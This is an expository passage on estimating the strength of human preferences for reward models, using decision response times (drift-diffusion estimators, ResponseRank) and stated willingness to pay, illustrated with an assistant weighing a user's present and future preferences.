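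They first tested this on artificial problems with ten options, where they could make every preference stronger or weaker. As preferences grew stronger, logistic regression got better at finding the best option, then got worse because nearly every answer became predictable. The method that used response times was more accurate, especially for strong preferences.

They then used three datasets of real choices. In one, 42 people chose between gambles over foods; in another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a reference snack, ten times per snack; and in the third, 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. For each person, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to the recorded choices and times, simulated new ones from the fitted model, and checked how often each method found that person's best option from the simulated data within a fixed total answering time.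 Their plots of error rates across people show that using times reduced errors in all three datasets. Since the simulated people obeyed the model exactly, this shows only that the estimator works if the model is right. The methods also had to find only each person's best option, not how far apart the options were in value.

### Learning when each pair appears only once

The regression divides the average choice by the average response time, so it requires several answers to the same question. The drift-diffusion formula applies to this ratio of averages, which differs from the average of the ratios for single answers. If Mara picks practice twice, in 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, the ratio of averages is 1/0.4, or 2.5, but the single-answer ratios are 5 and 1.7, which average 3.3. Reward-model data rarely repeat a pair, so developers need another way to estimate the ratio of averages.

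Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt the idea to reward models, including neural networks. Their method first trains a model to predict the mean decision time for each pair. With the barrier set to 1, the obvious next step is to choose the reward difference r that minimizes the average of

(c − r·t̂)²,

where t̂ is the predicted mean time. But any error in t̂ then goes straight into r. They therefore minimize

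(c − (T − t̂)·r̂ − r·t̂)²,

where T is the decision time actually recorded and r̂ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, usually from choices alone. If the predicted mean time is too long, T will on average fall short of it, and the extra term compensates. For a single pair with plenty of data, the best-fitting value works out as

r = true difference + (t̂ − true mean time) × (r̂ − true difference) / t̂.

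With the corrected loss, the error in the final estimate depends on the product of the errors in the predicted time and the first estimate. When both errors are small, their product is smaller still. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. Suppose the true difference is 3, so the true mean time is 0.33, but the predicted time is 0.40 and the first estimate is 2.5. The obvious loss gives a final estimate of 2.49, and the corrected loss gives 2.91.

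Sawarni and colleagues also explain why learning from choices alone gets much harder as rewards grow. When the reward difference m is large, the information in a choice is roughly 4a²e^(−2am), where a is the barrier. With a barrier of 1, each extra unit of reward difference divides this information by e², or about 7.4, so the developer needs about 7.4 times as many choices for the same precision. The variance of the choice-only estimate can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, whereas with response times it grows only polynomially. The exponential growth is a worst case, and the error grows more slowly if the data include some pairs with similar rewards, because those pairs still reveal the feature weights that all pairs share.

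All of their experiments use simulated choices and response times. In one, random neural networks supplied the true rewards and the models trained on 2,000 pairs. With a barrier of 0.5, the mean squared error in the estimated rewards was 13.1 from choices alone and 9.3 with the corrected loss, a reduction of 29%. With a barrier of 2.5, the errors were 20.2 and 10.1, a reduction of 50%. The correction helped much less with choosing the better option. It reduced the reward lost through wrong choices by 15% and 18%, and the obvious loss did about as well on that measure.

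Their most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of images generated from text prompts. The researchers treated scores from PickScore, an existing scoring model, as a person's true rewards and simulated choices and response times from them. The corrected loss again had the lowest error, but the test used no human response times.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid predicting the mean time at all. For each choice, they compute

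(t/2)·g² − c·g,

where t is the recorded decision time and g is the model's estimate of m/a for that pair. For one choice, this is smallest when g = c/t. Averaged over many choices, it is smallest when g equals the mean choice divided by the mean time, which is what the formula requires. The method also works if evidence starts from a random point instead of zero, a common addition to the model that allows for fast mistakes. As long as the starting points average zero, the argument for the ratio still holds, and the developer doesn't need to know how they are distributed.

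They tested it on response times recorded from 100 people, who had each made about 141 choices between some money now and $10 later. They trained a separate model for each person on 100 of the choices and predicted the rest. Using response times as well as choices reduced the error rate modestly, from 7.54% to 6.27%. It also raised the model's estimate of patience for almost 90% of the people. This matters for the assistant because it is trying to measure the relative value of two things someone wants.

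About 95% of recorded response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the drift-diffusion model were exactly right, only roughly 80% should have, so the fitted models seem to overestimate how much a person's response times vary.

### Adapting to a user the model has not seen

Mara's later self is effectively a new user. An assistant that has learned the preferences of thousands of people might work out hers from a few answers, without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study this in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, using transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer receives a few of a person's past choices as part of its input and predicts the next one.

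They prove that a simple one-layer transformer can fail at this if it sees only choices. It summarizes the examples by averaging the feature differences, each multiplied by the choice. Because choice probabilities level off near 100%, this average is a nonlinear function of the person's true feature weights. The transformer then estimates the weights from the average using a fixed linear formula, but no such formula can recover them correctly for everyone. Its predictions for some new users therefore stay wrong no matter how many examples it receives.

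The paper's introduction extends this to "expressive transformer architectures", but the proof covers only a network too simple to fit a logistic regression. Given enough varied data, ordinary logistic regression on the same examples would recover the weights, so choices alone do contain the missing information in this setting.

Replacing each choice with the ratio of mean choice to mean time removes the problem, because the ratio is already linear in the feature weights. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that the predictions then approach the correct values for any new user as the amount of training data, the number of examples from that user and the number of annotators per question grow, provided the annotators share the same preferences. An assistant that can ask only Mara would have to ask her each question several times instead, and she may remember her answers.

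With simulated choices and response times, adding the times raised accuracy on a new type of user from 78.3% to 89.1% for the simple network and from 69.4% to 87.5% for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For familiar types of user, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.8% for the simple network and from 92.5% to 90.5% for GPT-2. The researchers also trained GPT-2 on recorded times from the 42 people who chose between food gambles, holding back a small group as the new users. Adding times raised accuracy on that group from 58.1% to 60.5% with 4 examples and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16, compared with about 50% for guessing. The gain with 16 examples is the largest on recorded data in any of these papers.

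### Averaging over people who disagree

When choices are pooled, a weak preference held by the majority can outweigh a strong one held by the minority. Suppose 60% of the assistant's records come from Mara's present self, with a drift of 1 towards practice, and 40% from her later self, with a drift of 3 towards free evenings. With a barrier of 1 at both dates, 53% of the pooled choices favor practice, so the Bradley–Terry model scores practice higher. But the average drift is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favors free evenings. The simple ratio of mean choice to mean time also has the wrong sign, at +0.1, because it assumes that all the answers share one drift.

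Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem for anonymous annotators who may each answer only once. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, and prove that the average of these products equals the average drift, however drifts vary across people. With a barrier of 1, the weight is about 4 for a choice made in 0.2 seconds, about 1 for one made in 0.5 seconds, and about 0.16 for one made in 1 second. The later self's quick decisions therefore count for more, and with enough data the estimate from Mara's records would approach −0.6.

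This is Pettigrew's weighted sum, but nobody chose the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which are just the shares of records from each date. An assistant that knows the dates should estimate each self's preferences separately and choose the weights deliberately, but developers who pool anonymous data often can't.

Calculating the weights requires knowing the barrier, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest answers. Drift has little effect over very short times, so the rarity of very fast answers mostly reflects how far away the barriers are. They prove that their estimates of the barrier and the average drift both approach the true values as data accumulate. A result they cite from Gölz and colleagues implies that without response times, even a planner with unlimited choice data can pick an option with only about half the average utility of the best one when the barrier is 2.

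In simulations with up to ten million choices, the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling at a level set by how much people disagreed, while the error of the new method kept shrinking. The test with recorded times used 13,793 choices by 98 people, from the same money-and-delay experiment as before, to recover the group's average weights on money and delay from anonymous samples. Accuracy was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in exactly the same proportion. With 5,000 choices, the method reached about 0.998 (an error of about 4 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 (about 6.5 degrees) for choices alone. The "true" average was itself estimated by fitting each person's choices without times. Cosine similarity ignores overall strength, so the result concerns the balance between money and delay, not how much people cared about either.

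### Subtracting the reading time

The formulas all use decision time, but a computer records response time, which includes reading. In the three food and snack datasets, the fitted reading times averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds, often longer than a decision with a strong drift would take. If the assistant doesn't subtract a reading time of 0.75 seconds, the ratios for drifts of 3 and 5 are 0.92 and 1.05, so the stronger preference looks 14% stronger instead of 67%.

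Li and colleagues found that using total response times made almost no difference to their results. That makes sense for their task, because in this example total response times preserve the order of the options but not the distances between them.

Sawarni and colleagues' corrected loss seems sensitive to a mistake in the assumed reading time, although they argue that it is barely affected. Suppose every decision time is 0.1 seconds too long, and the predicted mean times are too long by the same amount because the model learned them from the same data. The two errors cancel in T − t̂, so the correction does not remove the error. With a barrier of 1, the loss then estimates a true difference of 5 as about 3.3 and a true difference of 3 as about 2.3.

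Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate reading time along with the barrier if reading time is the same for every answer. It won't be for language-model responses, which vary enormously in length. Echenique and colleagues suggest treating length as another feature that affects the drift, which may help, but the measured response time still includes reading time. This is less of a problem for Mara's assistant, because it can word its questions about evenings almost identically.

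### What all the methods assume

These estimators differ in their statistics but share a view of how people decide. Most of the proofs also take utility to be a weighted sum of known features. The shared assumptions are:

- **Drift measures utility.** The drift must equal the utility difference, with the same amount of noise for every pair. If Mara instantly takes a free coffee because the comparison is easy, the model will treat that as a strong preference.
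- **The clock measures deciding.** If she looks away for ten seconds, she will appear indifferent. A stray tap after 0.1 seconds has the opposite effect, with a weight of about 9 in the method for mixed populations. Li and colleagues name wandering attention as a limitation of their own approach, and Kaufmann and colleagues, who also train reward models on response times, discuss other complications.
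- **The reading time is known or can be estimated.** An error here distorts strong preferences most, which are the ones that times were supposed to help with.
- **The barrier is constant.** It must stay fixed during each decision and be the same for all the answers that a method pools. If it varies between people, the estimate from the fastest answers settles on the lowest barrier in the group. If Mara takes more care over important questions, her ratio, m/a, will make her look less interested in them, and if her caution changes over the year, the same drift will give a different ratio at each date.

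## Checking whether response times track preference strength

All of these estimators assume that people answer faster when one option is worth much more to them than the other. Simulated people do so by construction, so the assumption has to be tested on real people. Because nobody can observe preference strength directly, researchers estimate each person's preferences from a full set of choices, then check whether that person answered faster when the estimated difference in value was larger.

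### Slow answers near indifference

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) analyzed four experiments in *Revealed strength of preference*. In the first two, 61 and 39 people chose between a sure amount and a gamble. In the third, 41 people chose between money now and more money later, and in the fourth, 30 people divided money between themselves and a stranger.

For each kind of choice, a single number described a person's preferences. For gambles it was loss aversion, which is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. Each question has an indifference value, the number at which a person would find both options equally good. For example, someone with a loss aversion of 1.6 would be indifferent between nothing and an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. In every experiment, average response times were longest when the person's own number matched the question's indifference value,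 and fell as the difference between them grew.

One of the gambling experiments opened with that $12 gamble, and 44 of the 61 people refused it. Among those 44, people who refused faster tended to be more loss-averse over the whole experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, ranking two randomly chosen refusers by response time would put them in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With several questions that most people had answered the same way, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.84, though each came from only 19 to 26 people.

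Konovalov and Krajbich then estimated preferences from response times alone. They took the slowest tenth of each person's answers, calculated the number that would make someone indifferent on each of those questions, and averaged the results. These estimates correlated with the choice-based ones at 0.44 to 0.71. The method works because long response times occur almost only near indifference, whereas short ones can occur at any preference strength. An assistant could use it by offering Mara various sums to skip a practice session. Her slowest answers should cluster around the sum she values about as much as the session.

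Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a model of preferences. In two of the experiments, people answered every question twice. In the gambling experiment, they took a median of 2.36 seconds to give answers they later reversed and 1.4 seconds to give answers they later repeated. In the experiment on choosing between money now and money later, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds.

These decisions averaged one to three seconds. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, where a long time might reflect careful thought instead of indifference. If Mara spends ten minutes on the two-year contract, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she barely cares about it.

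### Discount rates from times alone

Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, compared choices and times in three studies with 712 people in total. Each person answered 27 questions such as whether they would prefer $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The researchers assumed that a dollar delayed by τ days is worth 1/(1 + ατ) dollars now, where α is the discount rate. They estimated α once from the choices. They then estimated it again from the times alone, using

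predicted time = b₀ + b₁ × (question number) + b₂ × 2/(1 + e^(ω|Δ|)).

Here Δ is the difference in present value between the two options, and ω controls how quickly a choice gets easier as that difference grows. The last fraction is 1 when the options are equally good and approaches 0 when one is far better. The computer searches for the values of α, ω and the three b's that best fit the recorded times.

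| Study | α from choices | α from times |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 0.0094 | 0.0112 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.0060 | 0.0043 |
| Online | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |

The second row has the largest relative gap. $50 in 30 days is worth about $42 now according to the choices and $44 according to the response times. Chabris and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the two columns, but a correlation across three pairs of numbers is weak evidence. When they estimated separate rates for small, medium and large rewards, which gives nine pairs, the correlation was 0.82. Their prediction test is more convincing. Estimates from the response times of 75 people predicted other people's choices correctly 83% to 84% of the time, and estimates from choices were correct 83% to 85% of the time.

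All of these are group averages. The researchers couldn't estimate a rate for each person from response times, because 27 noisy times were too few. Konovalov and Krajbich did get individual estimates, but mostly from people who had answered 100 to 300 questions. Mara's assistant can learn only from her, and she won't answer 200 questions about her evenings.

A discount rate measures how much less Mara values something tonight because it will arrive later, and it assumes that she will still want it when it does. The assistant can't rely on this rate either, because it doesn't show how strongly she will later want her evenings free. She could have a discount rate of zero and care fully about next year's evenings, even if she now wants to spend all of them on the cello.

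### A test that works for any noise

The earlier estimators assume that a particular process generates the noise in people's choices. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) ask what can be learned from response times without such an assumption. In their model, each time Mara chooses between A and B, she has a momentary utility difference D, which varies between occasions and averages u(A) − u(B). She picks A when D is positive and B when it is negative, and she answers faster the further D is from zero. The model doesn't specify how much faster, or what distribution D has.

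In this model, choice frequencies alone can't show which option she prefers. Suppose D is about +1 on 60% of evenings and about −3 on the other 40%. She picks A more often, but B has the higher utility because D averages −0.6. Her response times would hint at this, because she would choose B faster than A.

Let p be the share of occasions on which she picks A. Let F_A(t) be the share of her A choices that take at most t seconds, and F_B(t) the same share for her B choices. The theorem states that if

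F_B(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F_A(t) for every t,

then u(A) is at least as high as u(B) in every version of the model that fits her data. If the inequality is strict for some t, u(A) is higher. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler version of the condition: whatever time limit the assistant picks, Mara made at least as many A choices as B choices within it.

The proof rests on a standard way of writing an average:

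u(A) − u(B) = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv.

Mara answers faster when D is further from zero. Her A choices within t seconds are therefore the occasions when D is above some value v, and her B choices within t seconds are the occasions when D is below −v. If A choices are at least as common as B choices within every time limit, the bracket is never negative, so neither is the integral.

For very large t, both shares reach 1, so the condition requires p to be at least one half. Response times can therefore confirm that Mara prefers the option she picks more often, but they can't show that she prefers the other one. They can also be inconclusive, as in the example with +1 and −3, where the condition fails for both options.

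The condition can also serve as a check on other models. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it always holds for data from the drift-diffusion model. It also holds for any model in which noise is symmetric and bigger differences produce faster answers, even if random delays unrelated to the preference lengthen some response times. So if the condition clearly fails in Mara's records, the assistant should also doubt its Bradley–Terry estimates. One stray tap on B could break the condition by chance, so the assistant would need to allow for sampling error.

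### What symmetric noise adds

If D is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below its average, response times can also rank preferences by strength. Suppose the assistant asks Mara 20 times whether she would rather practise or see a film, and she usually picks practice. D is above its average half the time, and her ten fastest practice answers come from that half. The response time of the tenth fastest therefore corresponds to the average difference.

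Suppose this time is 1.1 seconds, and that in 20 choices between a free evening and the same film, the tenth-fastest choice of the free evening takes 1.6 seconds. Her preference for practice over the film is then stronger than her preference for a free evening over the film, so she prefers practice to a free evening, even though the assistant never offered her that choice. Comparing mean or median times could give the wrong answer, because the right percentile depends on how often she picked each option.

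If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the assistant can use the data to predict how often she would choose practice over a free evening. The prediction is the share of the 20 practice–film questions that she answered with "practice" within 1.6 seconds. If she did so on 14 of them, the prediction is 70%.

None of these results gives a common unit for comparing the strength of Mara's preferences tonight and next year. Suppose every value of D were twice as large, but each response time also required twice the difference. Her choices and response times would be the same. So her records from tonight and next year could look identical even if one preference were twice as strong as the other. To rule this out, the assistant would have to assume that the link between utility and speed had not changed in the meantime.

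### Predicting choices that people have not yet made

The third-option method predicted choices better than standard methods in two existing datasets in which people had faced the same gambles repeatedly. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani held back some of the choices and tested how well each method predicted them. The third-option method correctly predicted 76% in one dataset and 72% in the other. Standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution for the noise, predicted at most 60% and 59%. In an earlier test on snack choices, the third-option method correctly predicted 81%.

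It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from response times, because the method also avoids assuming a formula for utility. Some of its predictions don't use times. For example, if someone usually picks gamble A over the reference gamble and the reference gamble over gamble B, the choices alone imply that they prefer A to B. To predict choice frequencies, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed that noise has the same shape for every pair, and the advantage over standard methods disappeared. The strongest result is therefore about which option people prefer, which Mara's assistant already knows for both of her selves.

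### Relaxing the drift-diffusion model

Echenique and colleagues also aim to estimate numerical utilities, but they make weaker assumptions about how people decide. To use their loss function, described earlier, the developer only needs to be able to write the ratio of mean choice to mean response time as a function of the utilities, and doesn't need to know the full distribution of response times.

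This lets them fit race models, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. Race models can handle three or more options, but on the choices between money now and $10 later, the one they tried got 12.2% of held-out choices wrong, about twice the error rate of the drift-diffusion model trained on choices and response times.

A developer still has to choose a model, and the error from choosing the wrong one is predictable. Echenique and colleagues show that minimizing the loss then gives the closest fit the model allows, with each pair weighted by its mean response time. Pairs that people decide slowly count most, so the fit can be worst where preferences are strong and decisions are fast.

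### Other reasons for fast and slow answers

Mara can answer quickly or slowly for reasons unrelated to how much she cares. Some of these reasons affect only her speed, while others also affect her choices.

| Cause | Effect on her answers | Error if the assistant ignores it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer text | Slower | Preference looks weaker | Compare only questions of similar length |
| Personal speed, or a new device | All times longer or shorter by a similar factor | Every preference looks weaker or stronger | Time a task with an obvious answer in each session |
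| More caution | Slower but more consistent | Looks weaker from times, stronger from choices | See whether speed and consistency move in opposite directions |
| Time pressure | Faster but less consistent | Looks stronger from times, weaker from choices | Remove the limit and repeat some questions |
| Practice | Faster as the session goes on | Later questions seem to involve stronger preferences | Shuffle the questions and model their position |
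| Fatigue | Usually slower late in the session | Later questions seem to involve weaker preferences | Repeat early questions at the end |
| Guessing | Very fast, with choices close to 50–50 | Looks stronger from times | See whether the fastest answers are the least consistent |
| Two very attractive options | Possibly faster | Looks stronger | Improve both options equally and see whether times fall |

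The check for caution works because a stronger preference, unlike caution, makes answers faster as well as more consistent. The check for guessing also relies on this link between speed and consistency. In all of Konovalov and Krajbich's comparisons, people's faster answers fitted their other choices better than their slower answers did (for example, 89% against 80% for gambles). If Mara's fastest answers fit her other choices worse than her slow ones do, she is probably guessing.

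Time limits also remove data selectively. In the experiment on money now or later, people had three seconds to answer, and the researchers excluded the 2.6% of trials on which they ran out of time. People probably liked the two options about equally on those trials, so excluding them makes preferences look slightly stronger on average.

Chabris and colleagues adjusted their response-time data for practice, guessing and distraction. People were unusually slow on the first two questions and then sped up steadily, so the researchers dropped those two questions and modeled the remaining trend. They excluded anyone who gave three or more answers in under 0.2 seconds, which is too fast to have read the question. They also dropped the slowest 2% of answers, measured against each person's own average. One answer had taken 59 seconds, compared with a study mean of 3.4 seconds.

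Practice causes a problem for an assistant that chooses its questions based on earlier answers. In one of the gambling experiments, a program used each answer to pick a more informative next question, which tended to bring people closer to indifference. This should have slowed their responses, but practice was speeding them up. Konovalov and Krajbich left this experiment out when they estimated preferences from response times alone.

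Overall attractiveness is the hardest cause to rule out, because the models differ on whether it affects response times. In the drift-diffusion model, only the difference between the options affects speed. In the race model that Echenique and colleagues analyze, the mean time also depends on how good both options are. Raising both options' scores by 1 in the race model leaves Mara's choice probabilities unchanged but cuts her mean time by 63%. If the race model is right, she may choose faster between two wonderful evenings than between two dull ones, even when the gap within each pair is the same. The race model's poor predictions count against it, but they don't directly test whether overall attractiveness affects speed.

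### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues designed their method, ResponseRank, for data with many of these problems. It doesn't use a formula to convert seconds into utility. It assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences. It works as follows:

1. The developer sorts the comparisons into groups, for instance by annotator and text length.
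2. Within each group, the program ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. It adds an imaginary item with a strength of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. It trains the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The strength of a comparison, s, is the score of the chosen option minus the score of the rejected one. For a group with two comparisons, the first faster than the second, the probability of the ranking is

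e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary item, since e⁰ = 1. This ranking has a probability of 49% if the strengths are 2 and 1, but only 22% if they are swapped, so training favors a larger score difference for the faster answer. The imaginary item pushes both strengths above zero, which teaches the model which option won. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data.

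The researchers first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices and response times. The simulated annotators differed greatly in speed, and each training set had at most 50 comparisons. ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% as much data. The researchers also measured how well it learned preference strength, using the distance correlation described earlier, where 1 is a perfect score.

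| Method (all 50 comparisons) | Drift-diffusion times | Times from another noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, choices only | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResponseRank | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| ResponseRank with all annotators in one group | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Grouping the response times made a large difference. When the method ranked all the annotators' times together, it learned preference strength less well than a model that didn't use times. In another simulation, where all annotators were equally fast, ranking their times together did no worse than Bradley–Terry.

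The test on real language data was much less encouraging. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, with four annotations per pair. They then scored the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Bradley–Terry scored 52.6%. ResponseRank scored 47.2% with recorded response times, about the same as the 47.7% it scored with random rankings, even though the researchers had grouped the times by annotator and text length.

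ResponseRank did improve on Bradley–Terry when it ranked comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed. It scored 55.6% and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. But agreement between people doesn't measure how strongly any one person prefers something, and Mara's assistant has no panel of annotators to consult. Ranking by the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference gave 53.2%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

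Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because the annotators also had to rate several qualities of each answer and explain their choices, and the recorded time included all of that. This seems plausible, and a dataset that timed only the choice would be a fairer test. For now, the evidence that response times reflect preference strength comes from short laboratory questions. Fortunately, these are closer to "Practice or a free evening on Tuesday?" than to comparing two long chatbot answers.

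### Comparing times across a year

The results for ungrouped times suggest that the assistant should compare Mara's response times only within a session. But it needs to compare her preference for practice tonight with her preference for free evenings in a year, and those answers will come from different sessions.

Suppose she answers ten questions tonight and ten next year, and the choice between practice and a free evening is her second-fastest answer both times. She picks practice tonight and the free evening next year. Each preference is then among her stronger ones at that date. But if she cared half as much about everything next year, her answers could still have the same order from fastest to slowest, even though her later preference would be half as strong as her present one.

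Training one reward model on both sessions wouldn't necessarily solve this, even though it would score all her preferences on one scale. The formula for the rankings includes its own noise and assumes the same amount in every group. If she is more distracted next year, the model will therefore tend to understate the strength of her later preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The distance correlation wouldn't reveal the mistake if the researchers calculated it separately for each date, because it ignores the unit, so both dates could have a perfect score of 1 even if the later strengths were estimated at half their true size.

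The assistant could ask the same reference question in both sessions, such as whether she would rather have tea or coffee. If she picks practice faster than she picks tea tonight, and picks the free evening more slowly than she picks tea next year, that suggests her present preference is stronger. But this only follows if she prefers tea to coffee as strongly next year as she does tonight, and comparing times within each session can't show that.

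## Asking how much the user would pay

If Mara says tonight that she would give up $10 to practise on a Tuesday, and says next year that she would give up $20 to keep a Tuesday free, the assistant can compare the two answers only if it knows what a dollar is worth to her at each date. Money still has some advantages over tea and coffee as a reference. The assistant doesn't have to repeat the question or time her answer. It can also separate strong preferences that choice frequencies can't, because she can name $50 as easily as $5.

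### What a sum of money measures

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) defines willingness to pay as the highest price a person would pay for something. At that price, she is indifferent between buying it and keeping her money. For a choice between two options, willingness to pay is the most money she would pay to get one instead of the other.

Suppose Mara has M dollars, and each dollar adds λ to her utility however many she has. If W is the most she would pay to have A instead of B, then A with W dollars less is exactly as good to her as B:

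u(A) + λ(M − W) = u(B) + λM.

Solving for W gives

W = (u(A) − u(B)) / λ.

Willingness to pay is therefore the utility difference divided by λ, the value of an extra dollar. Economists call utility of this form quasi-linear in money. On any given date, λ is the same for every question, so a preference the user would pay $10 for is twice as strong as one they would pay $5 for. The formula contains no noise scale or barrier.

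A constant λ is a reasonable assumption for small sums, but each dollar matters more as money runs out. Suppose Mara has $100 and gets a utility of 100 × ln(m) from m dollars, so that λ starts at about 1. She would pay $9.52 for a utility difference of 10, close to the $10 that the formula gives. She would pay $63 for a difference of 100 and $86 for a difference of 200, so doubling the strength of her preference raises the sum by little more than a third. She can't pay more than she has, so very strong preferences are hard to tell apart here too.

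*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks that follow from the quasi-linear formula. If Mara would pay up to $6 to have practice instead of a split week, and up to $3 to have a split week instead of free evenings, she should pay up to $9 to have practice instead of free evenings. And if she would pay up to $30 for one concert ticket and up to $22 for another, she should pay up to $8 to swap the second for the first. If her answers fail either check by a wide margin, no single set of dollar utilities fits them.

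### A procedure that rewards the truth

Someone who expects to haggle has a reason to name a low figure. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a procedure in 1964 that removes this reason. Suppose the music school has a practice room available on Tuesday, and Mara will have a free evening if she doesn't take it. The procedure works as follows:

1. Mara names the most she would pay for the session.
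2. A computer draws a price at random, say between $0 and $20.
3. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the session at the drawn price.
4. If the price is higher, she keeps her money and has the evening free.

Her figure determines whether she buys the session, but the computer's draw sets the price. Suppose the session is worth $10 to her. If she says $14 and the computer draws $12, she pays $12 for something worth $10. If she says $6 and the computer draws $8, she misses a session she could have bought for $2 less than it was worth to her. Saying $10 avoids both mistakes.

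Answering honestly earns her only slightly more, though. Averaged over all the prices, she gains $2.50 by saying $10 and $2.10 by saying $6 or $14. A $4 error costs her an average of 40 cents, so she has little reason to think hard about the exact number.

The answers also seem to depend on which prices might be drawn. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes a growing body of experiments in which people's figures shifted with the distribution of prices. If the assistant drew from $0 to $20 tonight and from $0 to $40 next year, Mara's figure could change even if her preference hadn't. The random price also reintroduces a gamble, so her attitude to risk may again affect her answer. *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible* argues that the procedure doesn't always reward truthful answers, even when the item for sale involves no chance.

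Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that any measure based on real payments needs something finished to sell. The assistant can sell Mara a session this Tuesday, but for most other questions it can only ask her to imagine paying, and she loses no money by exaggerating.

### Why rankings cannot identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum applied this kind of question to training language models. They argue that rankings of answers leave out information developers need, and they prove it with an example of only two prompts.

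Suppose two language models give identical answers to all but two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem. Two users agree on both judgements, but one cares more about the medical answer and so prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. A training procedure that receives only each user's ranking of the answers to each prompt gets the same data from both users, so it must choose the same model for both. That model is wrong for one of them. More rankings don't help, because the two users agree on every one. So no procedure that uses only rankings can find the most preferred model for every possible user and every set of available models.

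Mara's opposite rankings leave her assistant with the same problem, with tonight and next year in place of the two prompts.

The theorem applies to error-free rankings, in which every record correctly shows which answer the person prefers. Asking again would produce the same record, so the data contain no choice frequencies. Real annotators are inconsistent, and if their choices vary as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the user who cares more about the medical answer will choose it more consistently, and the two users' data will differ. Whitfill and Slocum say their result covers the standard training methods, but those methods fit a Bradley–Terry model to choices that may be noisy, and the proof doesn't rule out learning preference strength from such choices. Their objections to learning it that way are practical and separate from the proof. For example, datasets seldom repeat a comparison.

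Their remedy is to ask the labeler for w, the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Training then adjusts the reward model's scores, r, to minimize the average of

(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)².

An improvement the user would pay $5 for should raise the score five times as much as one they would pay $1 for. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method finds the most preferred model if the data cover every pair of answers and an extra dollar always has the same value. They also adapted direct preference optimization to use these dollar amounts and compared this version with the ordinary one in experiments.

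### What the labelers' sums added

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of this work. They valued the better answer in more than 25,000 pairs, taken from public chatbot conversations and an existing preference dataset. One labeler put 6.34 on getting a proper list of data structures instead of a reply containing only a spreadsheet error message. The value for a pair of accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family" was 0.13. The labelers estimated that naming a sum added 6 to 10% to the time each pair took, an increase small enough to be worthwhile if the sums are informative.

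To test whether the sums users said they would pay were informative, the researchers trained one model on the sums and another only on which option won. They then compared the score differences each model implied with sums it had not seen. The mean squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on sums. This suggests that the sums contain a real signal, but the comparison favors that model because it was trained to predict the same quantity that the test measured.

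Their next experiment was closer to the theorem. Each labeler saw two small "models" that differed on only three prompts, chose the better answer to each prompt, and said how much they would pay for it. They then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers trained a mixture of the two models by adjusting a single number, the proportion of each model in the mixture. If each model has one fixed answer per prompt, training on the labelers' choices favors the model that won more prompts, while training on the amounts they would pay favors the model with the larger total.

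| Training data | Favored the preferred model, all 401 cases | Favored it in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Winners only | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because a method also counted as right when the labeler liked both models equally. That seems to have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. Of the other 36, the sums were right in 32 and the winners in 4.

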